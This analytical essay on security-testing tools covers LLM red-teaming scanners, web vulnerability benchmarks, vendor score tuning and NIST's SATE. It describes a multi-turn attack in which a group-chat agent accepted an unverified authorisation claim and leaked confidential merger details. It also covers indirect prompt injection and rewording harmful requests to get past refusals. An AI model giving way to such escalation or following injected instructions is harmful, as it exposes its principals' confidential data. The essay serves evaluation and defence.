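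A scanner that sends only one message can miss an attack that succeeds over several. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of Promptfoo against Clawith, a workplace platform with several AI agents. One agent served a group chat and could message a private agent that held a confidential memo about a merger. Promptfoo had an ordinary member's account and a limit of five messages. The group-chat agent refused the first request. By the fourth message it had accepted an unverified claim of authorisation, and after the fifth it fetched three confidential details from the memo and posted them to the group. A scanner that stopped after one message would have recorded a refusal. This was one run, so it does not show how often Promptfoo would succeed.

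### Rules, accounts and tools

A scanner without an application's rules cannot detect a breach of them, which is why no web scanner found the reusable coupon on WackoPicko. Giskard addresses this by generating tests from a description of the application, and its developers say it now also uses the specification of the agent's tools and the company's knowledge base. Generated rules can be wrong, so someone who knows the application still has to read them before the scan. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, Giskard generated a requirement that the assistant should offer users a way to report problems, although the description said that the assistant worked independently of any external mechanism. The evaluator then marked the model's proper refusal to help somebody hack a school's computers as a failure.

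To test how an agent treats different users, a scanner has to log in, keep its session and send its messages through the same channel as a real user. Zhou and colleagues wrote adapters that let Promptfoo, PyRIT and two other tools act in a particular role, such as a contributor to a private code repository or a third-party seller in an online shop. A company that wants similar coverage has to set up similar access and check that the messages arrived. Zhou and colleagues record failed deliveries and timeouts separately from attacks the agent resisted, because otherwise a scanner that never reached the agent could report no vulnerabilities.

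In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a product review or a web page that the agent reads during its normal work, instead of typing them into the chat window. garak has probes for hidden instructions, and Promptfoo, according to its developers, tests complete systems, including agents and document retrieval. But a scanner that pastes a hostile document into the prompt tests how the model reacts, not whether the application would have let an outsider's document reach the model.

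John-Mathews and Combessie, who work for Giskard, wrote in *Best AI agent red teaming tools in 2026* (June 2026) that garak had no support for tool calling. garak's documentation contradicts this, describing a probe that reads a list of the agent's tools, or asks the agent for one, then looks for weaknesses in each tool and attacks it over several turns. If the agent leaves a tool off the list, the probe will probably miss it, much as a crawler misses a page without links. The probe also checks whether it succeeded by talking to the agent, which is unreliable because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an agent may say that it has disclosed private information when it has not. Zhou and colleagues instead check sent messages for the protected data and the application's records for changes.

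Permissions need a separate test because an agent's refusal during a scan doesn't show whether anything besides the model would block the action. If only the model's instructions forbid an action, nothing will prevent it once an attacker gets the model to ignore those instructions. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, recommends bypassing the model and sending tool calls directly to the layer that should enforce access. The guide also recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional security tests, so web scanners are still useful for testing AI applications.

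A suite made up entirely of hostile prompts would also miss failures that occur without an attacker. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) looks at agents whose users mean no harm but give ambiguous requests or work in complicated settings. In these cases, the agent may choose an unsafe series of tool calls by mistake.

### Why a count of prompts is not coverage

The 2024 test suites were very uneven. The table shows how many prompts Brokman and colleagues counted in each category, with a dash where they listed none.

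| Attack category | garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 802 | 310 | 90 | 251 |
| Context and continuation | 2,852 | – | 100 | – |
| Code generation | 252 | – | – | 757 |
| Gradient-based | 41 | – | – | – |
| Multi-turn | – | 20 | – | – |

The "context and continuation" prompts, which are mostly meant to elicit bias about attributes such as ethnicity or religion, made up 72 per cent of garak's suite and more than half of all the prompts in the comparison. A buyer who looked only at the totals, 3,947 prompts for garak and 330 for PyRIT, might not have noticed that only PyRIT had a multi-turn category. The totals also count different things, because each of PyRIT's 20 multi-turn prompts opens a conversation that an attacker LLM continues, which can explore more than a single fixed prompt can.

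Probe counts are no easier to compare. The project page for *Augustus*, another LLM scanner, lists more than 210 probes for Augustus, more than 160 for garak, and "119 plugins + 36 strategies" for Promptfoo. A Promptfoo test can combine a plugin with a strategy, so the last figure could mean 155 items or as many as 4,284 combinations. Readers can't tell from either number which weaknesses a scan would find.

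Coverage is a fraction, and a count lacks the denominator. Damianakis and Psounis take theirs from a taxonomy of prompt injection with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The benchmarks that researchers usually use to test agents' defences contain attacks from only two to four of the six classes. To show why this matters, let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a target survives the best attacker who is limited to class c. If a test covers only some of the classes, then:

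lowest R(c) among the tested classes ≥ lowest R(c) among all classes

Suppose a target survives 95 per cent of scenarios in five classes and 40 per cent in the sixth. A test that leaves out the sixth class will report 95 per cent, but an attacker can still use that class. Even an adaptive attacker can overlook the method that works best. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 60 per cent of scenarios against a general adaptive attacker, but only 36 per cent against one that had to use a single technique.

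A high attack success rate (ASR) does not imply wide coverage either. In another experiment they cite, a search that kept returning to successful attacks had an ASR of 45.5 per cent and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that looked for new ones had an ASR of 40 per cent and found 81. The two measures can also rank defences differently. Of three defences in the same study, the one that lowered the ASR most removed only 12.5 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8 per cent.

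A taxonomy includes only the techniques its writers listed, so a scan could cover all 132 sub-techniques and still miss one that attackers invent later. OWASP advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance, state which parts of the system they tested and how thoroughly, and report the untested categories, because "coverage gaps are findings."

### Fixed suites and adaptive attackers

In several studies, attacks that adapt to the target found more vulnerabilities than fixed attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods, each given the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The paper's own adaptive search found 47 vulnerabilities, an earlier automated method found 23, templates from public benchmarks 18, three human experts 12, and random prompts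 5.

The gap between 47 and 18 is large, but the researchers designed both the winning method and the scoring rubric, and nearly all the figures come from one model. Some of their six categories are also hard to verify, including deliberate underperformance and "deceptive alignment", in which a model conceals its real aims. The researchers themselves decline to infer hidden intent from a single transcript. A more useful result shows that the total can hide poor coverage. A variant of their search that did not have to cover all six categories still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of the categories.

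Damianakis and Psounis had firmer evidence of success, because their main benchmark, AgentDojo, uses a program to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved in a simulated environment. Their tool, AutoPI, found a working attack for more than 90 per cent of the techniques in the taxonomy when it attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba. The methods it was compared with, including the benchmark's fixed templates and three other adaptive attackers, all covered 65 per cent or less. This measure of coverage favours AutoPI, though, because the same taxonomy guides its search, and one of the other adaptive attackers had a higher success rate. AutoPI also knew the user's task and could read what the agent did after each attempt, which few real attackers can.

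*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports another case in which automatically generated tests revealed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed suites. These results are consistent, but none of the studies ran a scanner such as garak with its default probes, so they do not show how much users of such a scanner would miss. Fixed suites also make it easier to compare successive scans, an advantage that a count of vulnerabilities does not measure.

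### Automated tools and human testers

The evidence on whether people or programs find more is contradictory. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at Crucible, a set of AI security challenges. Users who automated at least some of their work solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6 per cent. The rate was 76.9 per cent for purely automated attempts and 63.1 per cent for those that mixed automated and manual work. But only 3 to 5 per cent of users automated anything, and they may well have been the most skilled, so their success could reflect their ability as much as their programs.

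*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by contrast, holds that human attackers consistently outperform automated methods in evaluations of leading models, especially when a defence changes or a system is too complex for current automation. The researchers ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which people watched an agent's reasoning and tool calls and revised their attacks in response.

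The conflict is partly due to how effort was measured. Wei and colleagues limited everybody to the same number of queries, which suits a program that can use every query quickly and systematically. People are more likely to gain from time to think, or from knowledge that the program lacks. Most of these tests also set the goal in advance. The students' main advantage over the scanners on WackoPicko was working out what the site was supposed to forbid, which is unnecessary in a challenge with a stated goal.

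A fair comparison would give human testers and an off-the-shelf LLM scanner the same access to the same application and count the flaws each found. The published studies instead compare attack methods or the users of a challenge platform. Their results support using both people and automation but don't justify replacing one with the other. The systematic review also supports using both, based on Microsoft's experience of testing 100 AI products.

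### Trials with planted flaws

No published trial appears to have tested several LLM scanners against the same running application with planted flaws, though four projects come close.

GreyZone is the benchmark most similar to the WackoPicko test. It contains ten open-source agent applications, including an email assistant, a banking assistant and a smart-home controller, and 46 attack objectives with independent checks. The objectives describe what an attacker would like to achieve, but nobody knows whether all of them are achievable. Zhou and colleagues have published only two runs, both with Promptfoo. In the unsuccessful run, Promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent and failed to obtain a secret key. The benchmark provides no way to tell whether Promptfoo missed a weakness or the agent behaved soundly.

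If the other tools also ran on GreyZone, each success would prove that an objective was achievable, and any other tool's failure to achieve it would be a confirmed miss. The resulting list of flaws would be incomplete in the same way as Suto's.

*SkillSecurer* (2026) injected vulnerabilities into "skills", files of instructions that give an AI agent new abilities, and compared its own tool with scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent on the same files. The researchers counted a failed scan as a miss and checked whether each scanner's evidence concerned the injected flaw or something unrelated in the file. Without the second check, a tool that flags every file would seem to find every flaw. But these scanners read files, as static analysers do, and do not attack a running application.

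*AgentXploit* (2026) assembled 72 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 12 agent projects, each in a working environment with a program that confirms whether an attack succeeded. This gives the benchmark real ground truth, although it is for tools that can read the source code. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) is a useful demonstration of Promptfoo on a deliberately vulnerable chatbot, but it doesn't compare Promptfoo with other tools.

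John-Mathews and Combessie argue that AI tools cannot be tested against a database of known flaws the way web scanners can, because failures depend on the company, its data and its users. This argument is reasonable for misleading answers or unwelcome opinions, but much weaker for an agent that emails one customer's orders to another. A researcher can plant that flaw by removing a permission check and confirm an attack by looking at the outgoing mail.

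Without such trials, nobody can calculate a scanner's recall for an application's flaws. Suppose a scanner reports 12 real flaws. Its recall is 80 per cent if the application has 15 flaws and 20 per cent if it has 60, but the report looks the same in both cases. Running more tools can set an upper limit on recall. If three scanners together find 30 real flaws, the recall of the one that found 12 can be no higher than 40 per cent. There is no corresponding lower limit, because the application may have any number of flaws that every tool missed.

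### What a clean scan is worth

How much a clean scan should reassure an owner depends on the chance that the scan would have found a flaw if there was one. Call this chance r, and let q be the probability, before the scan, that the flaw exists. Leaving false alarms aside, the probability that it exists after a clean scan is:

q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + 1 − q)

Suppose the probability of a flaw before the scan, q, is 50 per cent. If the scanner's detection rate, r, is 90 per cent, a clean scan lowers that probability to 9 per cent. If r is 28 per cent, the average detection rate on WackoPicko, a clean scan lowers it only to 42 per cent. If the scanner cannot reach the flaw, r is zero and the probability stays at 50 per cent, however many prompts the scanner sends.

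For an LLM scanner, r is roughly the chance that the scan includes a successful attack on the flaw, multiplied by the chance that the evaluator recognises the success. Researchers have measured the second factor for many evaluators. Trials with planted flaws would measure the first. The owner of a web application can at least consult published detection rates, though these vary greatly from site to site.

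Zhou and colleagues take a negative result to mean only that the tool did not demonstrate the specified attack under the tested conditions. Derczynski and colleagues point out that providers update models while they are in use, sometimes from one day to the next, so a clean result can go out of date even if the application's owner changes nothing.

A clean scan is better evidence that known attacks still fail, provided the team sends the same prompts with the same settings and evaluator, and repeats them often enough to catch attacks that work only occasionally. Web developers similarly repeat the request that once exposed a flaw. John-Mathews and Combessie recommend turning every confirmed finding into a regression test, which runs again whenever the team changes the model, its instructions or its documents. These tests can catch a fix that has stopped working, but they include only attacks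 that somebody has already found.

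## Benchmark scores, vendor marketing and tuning to the test

Writing anonymously on a web security mailing list, ban.marketing.bs (2004) complained in *Re: An Open Letter (and Challenge) to the Application Security Consortium* that scanners failed badly on practice sites such as WebGoat but passed the test applications their own makers had written. The contributor claimed, without giving any data, that scanners found fewer than one in ten flaws on real sites. The discussion had begun with an open letter from OWASP to a group of security vendors who planned to draw up minimum criteria for web security and rate their own products against them. OWASP objected that the proposed criteria closely matched the flaws that this type of product could already detect. It offered instead to build a test application and have an independent company run the products on it, without letting the vendors see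 the code first.

Suspicions like these are hard to confirm. Doupé and colleagues also suspected tuning when they rejected SiteGenerator as a test site, but they named no scanner that had been optimised for it. In Suto's tests, some scanners did badly even on their own makers' demonstration sites. Documented tuning is easier to find, because the people who run benchmarks have often published the settings and the reasons for them.

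### The OWASP Benchmark

OWASP later built a public test, without the secrecy it had proposed in 2004. It released the first version of the OWASP Benchmark on 15 April 2015, with 20,983 small Java programs. OWASP says it cut version 1.2 to just under 3,000 programs so that web scanners could finish the test, and combined them into a running web application. Each program contains one possible flaw, and about half of the flaws are harmless. In one vulnerable case, the program reads a cookie and puts its value straight into a query to a directory server. A harmless case may look much the same but replace the visitor's input with fixed text before the query runs. The harmless cases are not repaired copies of the vulnerable ones, so they can't be used to calculate a discrimination rate.

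The score is the Youden index multiplied by 100. OWASP calculates the index separately for eleven types of flaw and averages the results, which gives each case in a small category more weight. *How ShiftLeft Achieved the Highest SAST Score on the OWASP Benchmark*, a white paper from the maker of a static analyser, lists 232 harmless cases for SQL injection in version 1.2 but only 20 for XPath injection, a similar attack on XML data. One false alarm in the XPath category therefore lowers a tool's score nearly twelve times as much as one in the SQL category.

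OWASP publishes the code of every case and a spreadsheet with the expected answers. Tool makers have used these to challenge some of the answers. For example, OWASP had marked some XSS cases as harmless because the attack would have to arrive in a cookie, which an attacker could set only by exploiting another XSS flaw. The makers of Fortify, Burp and Arachni disagreed. OWASP thought both sides had good arguments and removed the cases in August 2015.

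The published answers also make it easy to tune a tool to the Benchmark, and OWASP's own instructions include some ways to do so. Checkmarx's static analyser reports vulnerable code even in branches that can never run, because the company thinks developers should fix it. The Benchmark counts these reports as false alarms, so OWASP explains how to override the rule before the test. Another static analyser, Kiuwan, has a preset for the Benchmark. For ZAP, OWASP suggests switching off all but four kinds of check to save time, and admits that this is "a bit like cheating".

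All of this is disclosed, and OWASP asks anyone who publishes a score to list the version, the settings and any changes to the default rules. But a customer who runs Checkmarx with its normal rules is not using the configuration that earned the higher score.

### Contrast Security's 92 per cent

Contrast Security sells an interactive tool, which monitors an application from the inside while it runs. In January 2015 the company became a premier corporate member of OWASP. When OWASP (2015) announced the membership, it mentioned that Contrast's co-founder Jeff Williams had also helped to found OWASP.

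In a press release about the Benchmark, *Cyber Security Benchmark Highlights Legacy Product Failures* (23 September 2015), Contrast Security described its own product as "92% accurate". The best commercial and open-source static analysers each scored 33 per cent. The best open-source web scanner scored 18 per cent and the best commercial one 17 per cent. The company called its product a natural choice to "augment or replace" both kinds of tool.

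The word "accurate" made the gap look larger than it was. OWASP itself calls the result an accuracy score, but a tool that guesses at random scores 0 and still gets half the answers right. If half the cases are vulnerable, the share of correct answers is (1 + J)/2, where J is the Youden index. A score of 33 then means the tool was right about 66 per cent of the time, and a score of 92 means it was right 96 per cent of the time.

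Williams and the head of HP's Fortify division then argued in the news outlet Dark Reading. Chris Wysopal of Veracode followed with a more detailed criticism. Veracode had interests on both sides, since it sold a static analyser and resold Contrast's tool. Wysopal welcomed the Benchmark but had three objections.

The first was that OWASP supplies a script that visits every input form. An interactive tool needs such a script but would rarely have one in real use. Wysopal suggested multiplying the tool's score by the share of an application that testers normally reach. If that share were 65 per cent, Contrast's score would fall to 60, still well above 33. The web scanners had to do their own crawling, but this probably doesn't explain their low scores, because OWASP found that ZAP's ordinary crawler reached nearly all the cases.

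Wysopal's second objection was that people were comparing scores from different versions of the Benchmark. Contrast's chart probably made such a comparison. An interactive tool needs a running application, which OWASP first provided in the test version of 1.2, in August 2015. But ShiftLeft's white paper lists the scores of six commercial static analysers, the highest of which was 33, under version 1.1. The press release described a single benchmark with more than 21,000 cases.

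The third objection was to the formula. Wysopal thought that finding a flaw mattered more, up to a point, than avoiding a false alarm. He wanted OWASP to report the two rates separately so that buyers could decide how many false alarms they could handle.

OWASP's board acted on complaints about marketing and vendor neutrality. According to OWASP (2016), several members met the project's leaders and the vendor in October 2015, and the board held a two-hour meeting in November. On 9 December it moved the Benchmark back to Incubator status, the level for early projects, until it had several community supporters and was independent of vendors. The board was "not comfortable" with the way a vendor had used an "early stage and technically limited project" to promote its tool. It also called the Benchmark beneficial and worth developing.

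The board did not dispute the 92 per cent figure. Contrast could reasonably reply that the test was public and anyone with a licence could repeat it. The result is good evidence that Contrast's tool handled these small programs better than its rivals did. But OWASP warned that most real applications are considerably harder to analyse, so the result is weak evidence for replacing a static analyser.

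### What a near-perfect score shows

ShiftLeft's own score was 75. Its analyser found all 1,415 vulnerable cases in version 1.2 and wrongly flagged 290 of the 1,325 harmless ones. The company traced all the false alarms to three fragments of code that recur throughout the Benchmark. In two of them, the program stores the visitor's input alongside safe values and then retrieves a safe one. In the third, the program picks the second letter of "ABC", which is always B, so most of the code that follows can never run.

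The company wrote that it could have handled all three fragments and reached a false-positive rate of zero, but that this would have been "intellectually dishonest". The extra analysis was too expensive for the product it sold. A few routines could therefore have raised the score from 75 to 100 without any benefit to customers. (ShiftLeft also sold a second product that dealt with such false alarms while the application ran, so it had a commercial reason to leave them to that product. And it compared its score on version 1.2 with its commercial rivals' scores on version 1.1.)

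In 2024 Datadog, which also sells an interactive tool, scored 100 on the OWASP Benchmark. *Datadog Code Security achieves 100 percent accuracy in OWASP Benchmark* (Vicente and Engel, 2024) presents this score as proof of the tool's accuracy. It does not describe how Datadog developed its rules, and there is no evidence that Datadog wrote them for the test. But OWASP had published the answers years earlier, so a tool with rules written for the test could get the same score.

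A tool that misses none of 1,415 flaws probably misses fewer than about 0.2 per cent of flaws built from the same fragments and belonging to the same eleven types. Vicente and Engel point out that their product has more than 20 detection rules that the Benchmark does not test. A score of 100 rules out some serious weaknesses, and a buyer could fairly ask why another interactive tool scored much less, but it can't help the buyer choose between two tools that both reach it.

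### WAVSEP and its secret tests

Shay Chen, who created the WAVSEP test cases for web scanners, tried to find out whether vendors' improvements extended beyond the published tests. Chen compared 63 scanners in *WAVSEP 2013/2014 Score Chart* (2014). The cases for SQL injection, reflected XSS and two kinds of file attack had been public for about a year and a half, and some vendors ran them automatically whenever they built a new version. Chen added more than 250 cases for two other types of flaw and kept them secret until the results came out.

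Most of the maintained scanners did well on the public cases, and many had improved since 2012. Most did surprisingly badly on the secret cases, especially those that involved finding backup files left on a server. Chen suspected ordinary bugs, although the gap looks like the result of tuning to the public cases. Some scanners had checks named after the file types in the test, but those checks found nothing. Several scanners also did worse than before on public cases that had not changed. The secret cases also covered different types of flaw, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

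As a better test for memorised answers, Chen also ran most of the scanners against a second site, which had the same vulnerabilities but a different design and different addresses. A scanner that only recognised WAVSEP's pages would have failed there, but Chen does not report finding any such scanner.

Settings had a large effect on the scores. In the test of path traversal, which uses strings such as `../` to reach files elsewhere on a server, Arachni at first found 252 of 816 flaws, or 31 per cent. After its maker recommended switching on another plug-in, the same version found all 816. WebInspect's score rose from 72 to 91 per cent with settings from its vendor. Chen published these changes as dated updates that named the plug-ins. The updated scores represent what an expert could get from each scanner, while the first scores are closer to what a buyer would get without help. Chen also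 warned readers about the "100% trap" and advised them not to read much into differences of even 10 per cent.

The scanner project ZAP now maintains its own version of WAVSEP and publishes its scores on it. This is a conflict of interest, but *ZAP is Adopting WAVSEP* (ZAP, 2025) documents the changes. The original WAVSEP had not changed for 12 years. After the team updated the underlying software, many SQL injection flaws no longer worked because the test code checked for an error with an outdated name. ZAP's score improved significantly once the team corrected the name. The team also left out a rule that tests for SQL injection by timing, because it slowed the test site so much that ZAP missed other flaws.

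Both decisions seem reasonable, and the first corrected a real fault in the test. But a team that investigates its own tool's failures is more likely to find errors that lower the tool's score than errors that raise it. A rule that overloads a test site might also overload a customer's site.

### Licences that forbid publishing results

Independent testers could correct for vendors' choices, but many commercial licences stop them from publishing their results. Miller and Heymann, in *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, quote clauses from the licences of three static analysis tools. One clause forbids customers to publish "any benchmarks or other comparisons". They trace the practice to 1983, when Oracle changed its licence after a conference paper compared its database with six others.

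In 2009, Miller co-wrote a paper that compared the results of Fortify and Coverity with those of a human analyst, which the tools' licences still allowed. The tools found only a small share of the serious vulnerabilities that the analyst had found. Years later, lawyers for one of the two companies demanded that the university withdraw the paper. The university refused and prevailed, but both licences now prohibit publishing such comparisons.

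The terms for CodeSonar, a static analyser sold by AdaCore, forbid customers to disclose benchmark results without written approval. According to the slides *Vendor Truth Serum*, such clauses prevented a US Homeland Security project from telling users which flaws each tool covered. The slides also give a better example from Microsoft, which let customers publish benchmarks of a .NET component if they disclosed everything needed to repeat the test. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* reports that a New York court ruled against a restrictive clause in Network Associates' licences and that the company promised to appeal.

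Because of these licences, OWASP published its results for six commercial static analysers only under anonymous labels. Readers of Contrast's chart could not tell which product had scored 33 or how its operator had set it up. If vendors must approve every score before publication, the published scores will also tend to be flattering.

### Comparisons between LLM scanners

In the web cases, vendors could adjust a scanner to a fixed test site. In LLM testing, developers can also adjust the target to the scanner, because attack prompts are public and a company can use them to train its model or a guardrail (a filter that checks prompts or responses and blocks harmful ones). Website owners do something similar when they block a scanner's known attack strings instead of fixing the flaw.

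There is little evidence that anyone has tuned an LLM scanner to a benchmark, perhaps because no public scoreboard for LLM scanners has the standing that the OWASP Benchmark had. But vendors do publish comparisons that favour their own products. In one by Promptfoo, co-founder Ian Webster recommends Promptfoo for applications and agents and garak for checking known attacks. The comparison contains no test results, whereas Contrast published a number that others could try to reproduce. Webster also describes garak as focused on single replies, which is out of date now that garak has multi-turn probes. Giskard employees wrongly wrote that garak could not test tool calling, an error that also favoured their employer.

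Scores would not be enough to compare products unless vendors also agreed on the test settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Attacks in languages with little training data had a success rate of 96 per cent when scored by keyword matching and 2.7 per cent when scored by an LLM judge. A vendor could therefore try several reasonable set-ups and publish accurate figures from only the one in which its product came first.

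### Guardrails on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) gives the clearest figures on guardrails. Young tested ten freely available models, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and writing 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, classified 91 per cent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones. The other models were also less accurate on the new prompts.

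Some of these falls are misleading because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. Young's counts imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that blocks almost nothing would therefore score fairly well on the first set and very badly on the second, even if it had never seen either. The last two columns of the table leave out the harmless prompts. They give ranges estimated from Young's totals, because the number of harmless new prompts that each model classified correctly is unknown.

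| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

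The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain very large. LlamaGuard's apparent 26-point drop disappears, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set.

The two guardrails that did best on the public prompts may have trained on them, but Young acknowledges that the data cannot prove this. The new prompts were also subtler. In one, somebody claiming to work for a vendor asked how to get access to a vendor database. Public prompts tend to state the harmful aim openly, so a guardrail that had learned only to recognise blunt requests would also do better on them than on the new ones. Some of the new prompts could come from honest people, so letting those through would not always be a mistake. Young tested no commercial services, because their terms restrict adversarial testing, so buyers of those services have less independent evidence.

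*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall. ProtectAI's detector had a perfect F1 score of 1.0 on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored 0 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The researchers call this memorisation, but they were promoting a rival detector, and the two tests differ in kind. ProtectAI built its product to detect prompt injection, and the harmful JailbreakBench prompts are mostly plain requests for harmful material, with no injected instructions. Young counted JailbreakBench prompts as public, whereas *GuardNet* treats them as unseen. Whether a prompt is new depends on when the developers collected their training data, which outsiders often can't find out.

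### Models that recognise a test

Several models that rarely answered public attack prompts did so much more often when researchers reworded the prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed openly alarming language from requests in two common test sets but kept each request's purpose. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 4 to 88 per cent on AdvBench and from 11 to 79 per cent on HarmBench. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer versions have since replaced.

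These results show that a low success rate on the original prompts is weak evidence of how a model handles disguised requests. They do not show that the developers trained on AdvBench, since a model could learn to refuse alarming words from many other sources. The researchers used an LLM to judge which attacks had worked, and they work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing models. Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45 per cent of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to another prompt in the set, so, as with the fragments in the OWASP Benchmark, there are far fewer separate tests than cases.

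A model might also learn to recognise the form of an attack. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open models the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11 to 19 per cent with the jailbreaks, but it fell for three of the five larger models. Those three models may have refused anything that resembled a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. Maple and colleagues also consider evaluator error, genuine robustness and a failure to understand the altered prompts as explanations, and their data do not settle which is right.

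Harmless questions in the form of a jailbreak would help separate these explanations, because a model that refused them would be reacting to the form. The OWASP Benchmark's harmless cases serve the same purpose for web tools, since a tool that flags everything suspicious scores zero. Attack success rate has no such penalty, so a model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect result.

### Is training on known attacks legitimate repair?

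Developers can reasonably object that they are supposed to fix the weaknesses a test reveals. If a model stops answering a public jailbreak, its users are safer, particularly because attackers can copy public prompts too. The same defence applies to scanners. In remote file inclusion, an attacker makes a site load a file from elsewhere. Chen found that some products had ignored this attack in 2012 but detected it well in the next comparison. Penetration testers gained from that improvement even if WAVSEP was the reason for it.

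A change is a repair only if it also stops attacks that weren't in the test. WackoPicko's developer could stop the attack on the search box by escaping the search term, which would also stop scripts that no scanner had tried. Blocking only the string `<script>alert('xss')</script>` would pass the same scan but leave the site open to almost any other script. Similarly, training a model or guardrail on known prompts can protect it against other attacks or only against those prompts, and testers can't tell which by repeating the same prompts.

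The evidence on guardrails is mixed. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a guardrail on three types of attack that were not in its training data. At the default threshold, it caught all 60 attacks with added strings of odd characters, all 100 prompts in Base64 (a standard way of encoding text), and none of the 60 attacks that split up and restructured a request. Its developers had added a decoding step, and without that step it caught only 7 per cent of the Base64 prompts. With the threshold lowered from 0.25 to 0.03, it caught all 60 restructured attacks, but lowering the threshold can increase false alarms and cannot reduce them.

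Some training methods do seem to produce fixes that work beyond the training examples. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites work by Wang and Culotta, who added copies of training examples, each with a small change that reversed the correct label. A classifier trained this way has to learn which part of the text determines the label. Its performance held up on new kinds of data, while an ordinary classifier became much worse.

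A genuine repair can still make a benchmark score less informative. Let k be the share of test prompts that the developer trained on, a the share of those that the model resists, and b the share of unfamiliar prompts that it resists. Then:

score = ka + (1 − k)b

Suppose a model resists 99 per cent of familiar attacks and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 90 per cent of the test prompts are familiar, it scores about 95 per cent. If new prompts reduce the familiar share to 20 per cent, the same model scores about 68 per cent. A buyer who expects attackers to write their own prompts needs to know the model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks, which has little effect on the first score.

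Keeping the test prompts secret is one way to limit k. Maple and colleagues withhold their attacks, partly to prevent overfitting and partly to avoid helping attackers. The related safety benchmark from MLCommons has a public set of prompts for practice and a private one for the official score. However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find flawed tests. Tool makers could challenge the OWASP Benchmark's cookie cases only after reading them, and the ZAP team found WAVSEP's broken tests by running them by hand. Maple and colleagues therefore let authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the withheld material.

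## NIST's trials of static analysers on real and synthetic code

Vendors choose the settings behind their published scores, and many licences forbid anyone else to publish a comparison. The Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), which the US standards institute NIST began in 2008, avoids both problems because NIST chooses the code, the makers run their own tools on it, and researchers check the output. SATE has been the main neutral alternative to vendors' benchmarks for static analysers. Over six rounds, its organisers also learned how hard it is to find good test material, a problem that affects tests of any security tool.

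### How a round works

*Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2008* (Okun, Gaucher and Black, 2009) lists the exposition's main goals as research on large test sets, better tools and faster adoption of those tools. NIST prepares a set of programs and invites toolmakers to sign up. Each toolmaker runs its tool on the programs and returns the output for the researchers to analyse. The toolmakers and organisers then meet at a workshop, and NIST publishes a report.

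NIST does not rank the tools. It replaces their names with random letters, partly to avoid endorsing any product, and Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) tell readers of the *SATE VI Report* not to use the results to choose a tool. This policy probably helped attract toolmakers, whose number rose from nine in the first round to 14 in the fifth and 17 in the sixth. Several told the organisers that customers had demanded they take part. According to NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) V*, makers may publish their own results, though those that do well have more reason to.

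Because the tools are anonymous, a buyer can learn how much they vary but not which one to buy. The anonymity also makes some conflicts of interest hard to check. In the sixth round, GrammaTech supplied the program that planted bugs in one of the test cases, and its own analyser, CodeSonar, took part. Delaitre and colleagues write that this did not particularly help or hinder CodeSonar, but readers do not know which letter stands for it.

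The amount of output was a problem from the first round, when the tools returned about 47,000 warnings on ordinary open-source programs. From the second round on, the researchers checked thirty warnings from each tool's report, chosen at random with more weight on the severe ones, and looked for related warnings from the other tools.

Route Fifty's *NIST test puts software analysis tools through their paces* (2009) quotes the first report's conclusion that the tools "handled the code well". Nobody had a full list of the flaws in that code, so the conclusion could not be based on the share of flaws the tools missed.

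### Three properties of good test material

The organisers decided that ideal test material would be realistic (as complex as the software people use), contain enough flaws of each type for statistics, and have ground truth (the known location of every flaw). Cohen, Cupif and colleagues explain in *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* that each kind of material available for the fifth round, SATE V, had only two of these properties.

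| Test material | Realistic | Enough cases | Ground truth | What NIST could fully measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production software | Yes | Yes | No | Precision, overlap |
| Software with known, published vulnerabilities | Yes | No | Yes | Recall, overlap |
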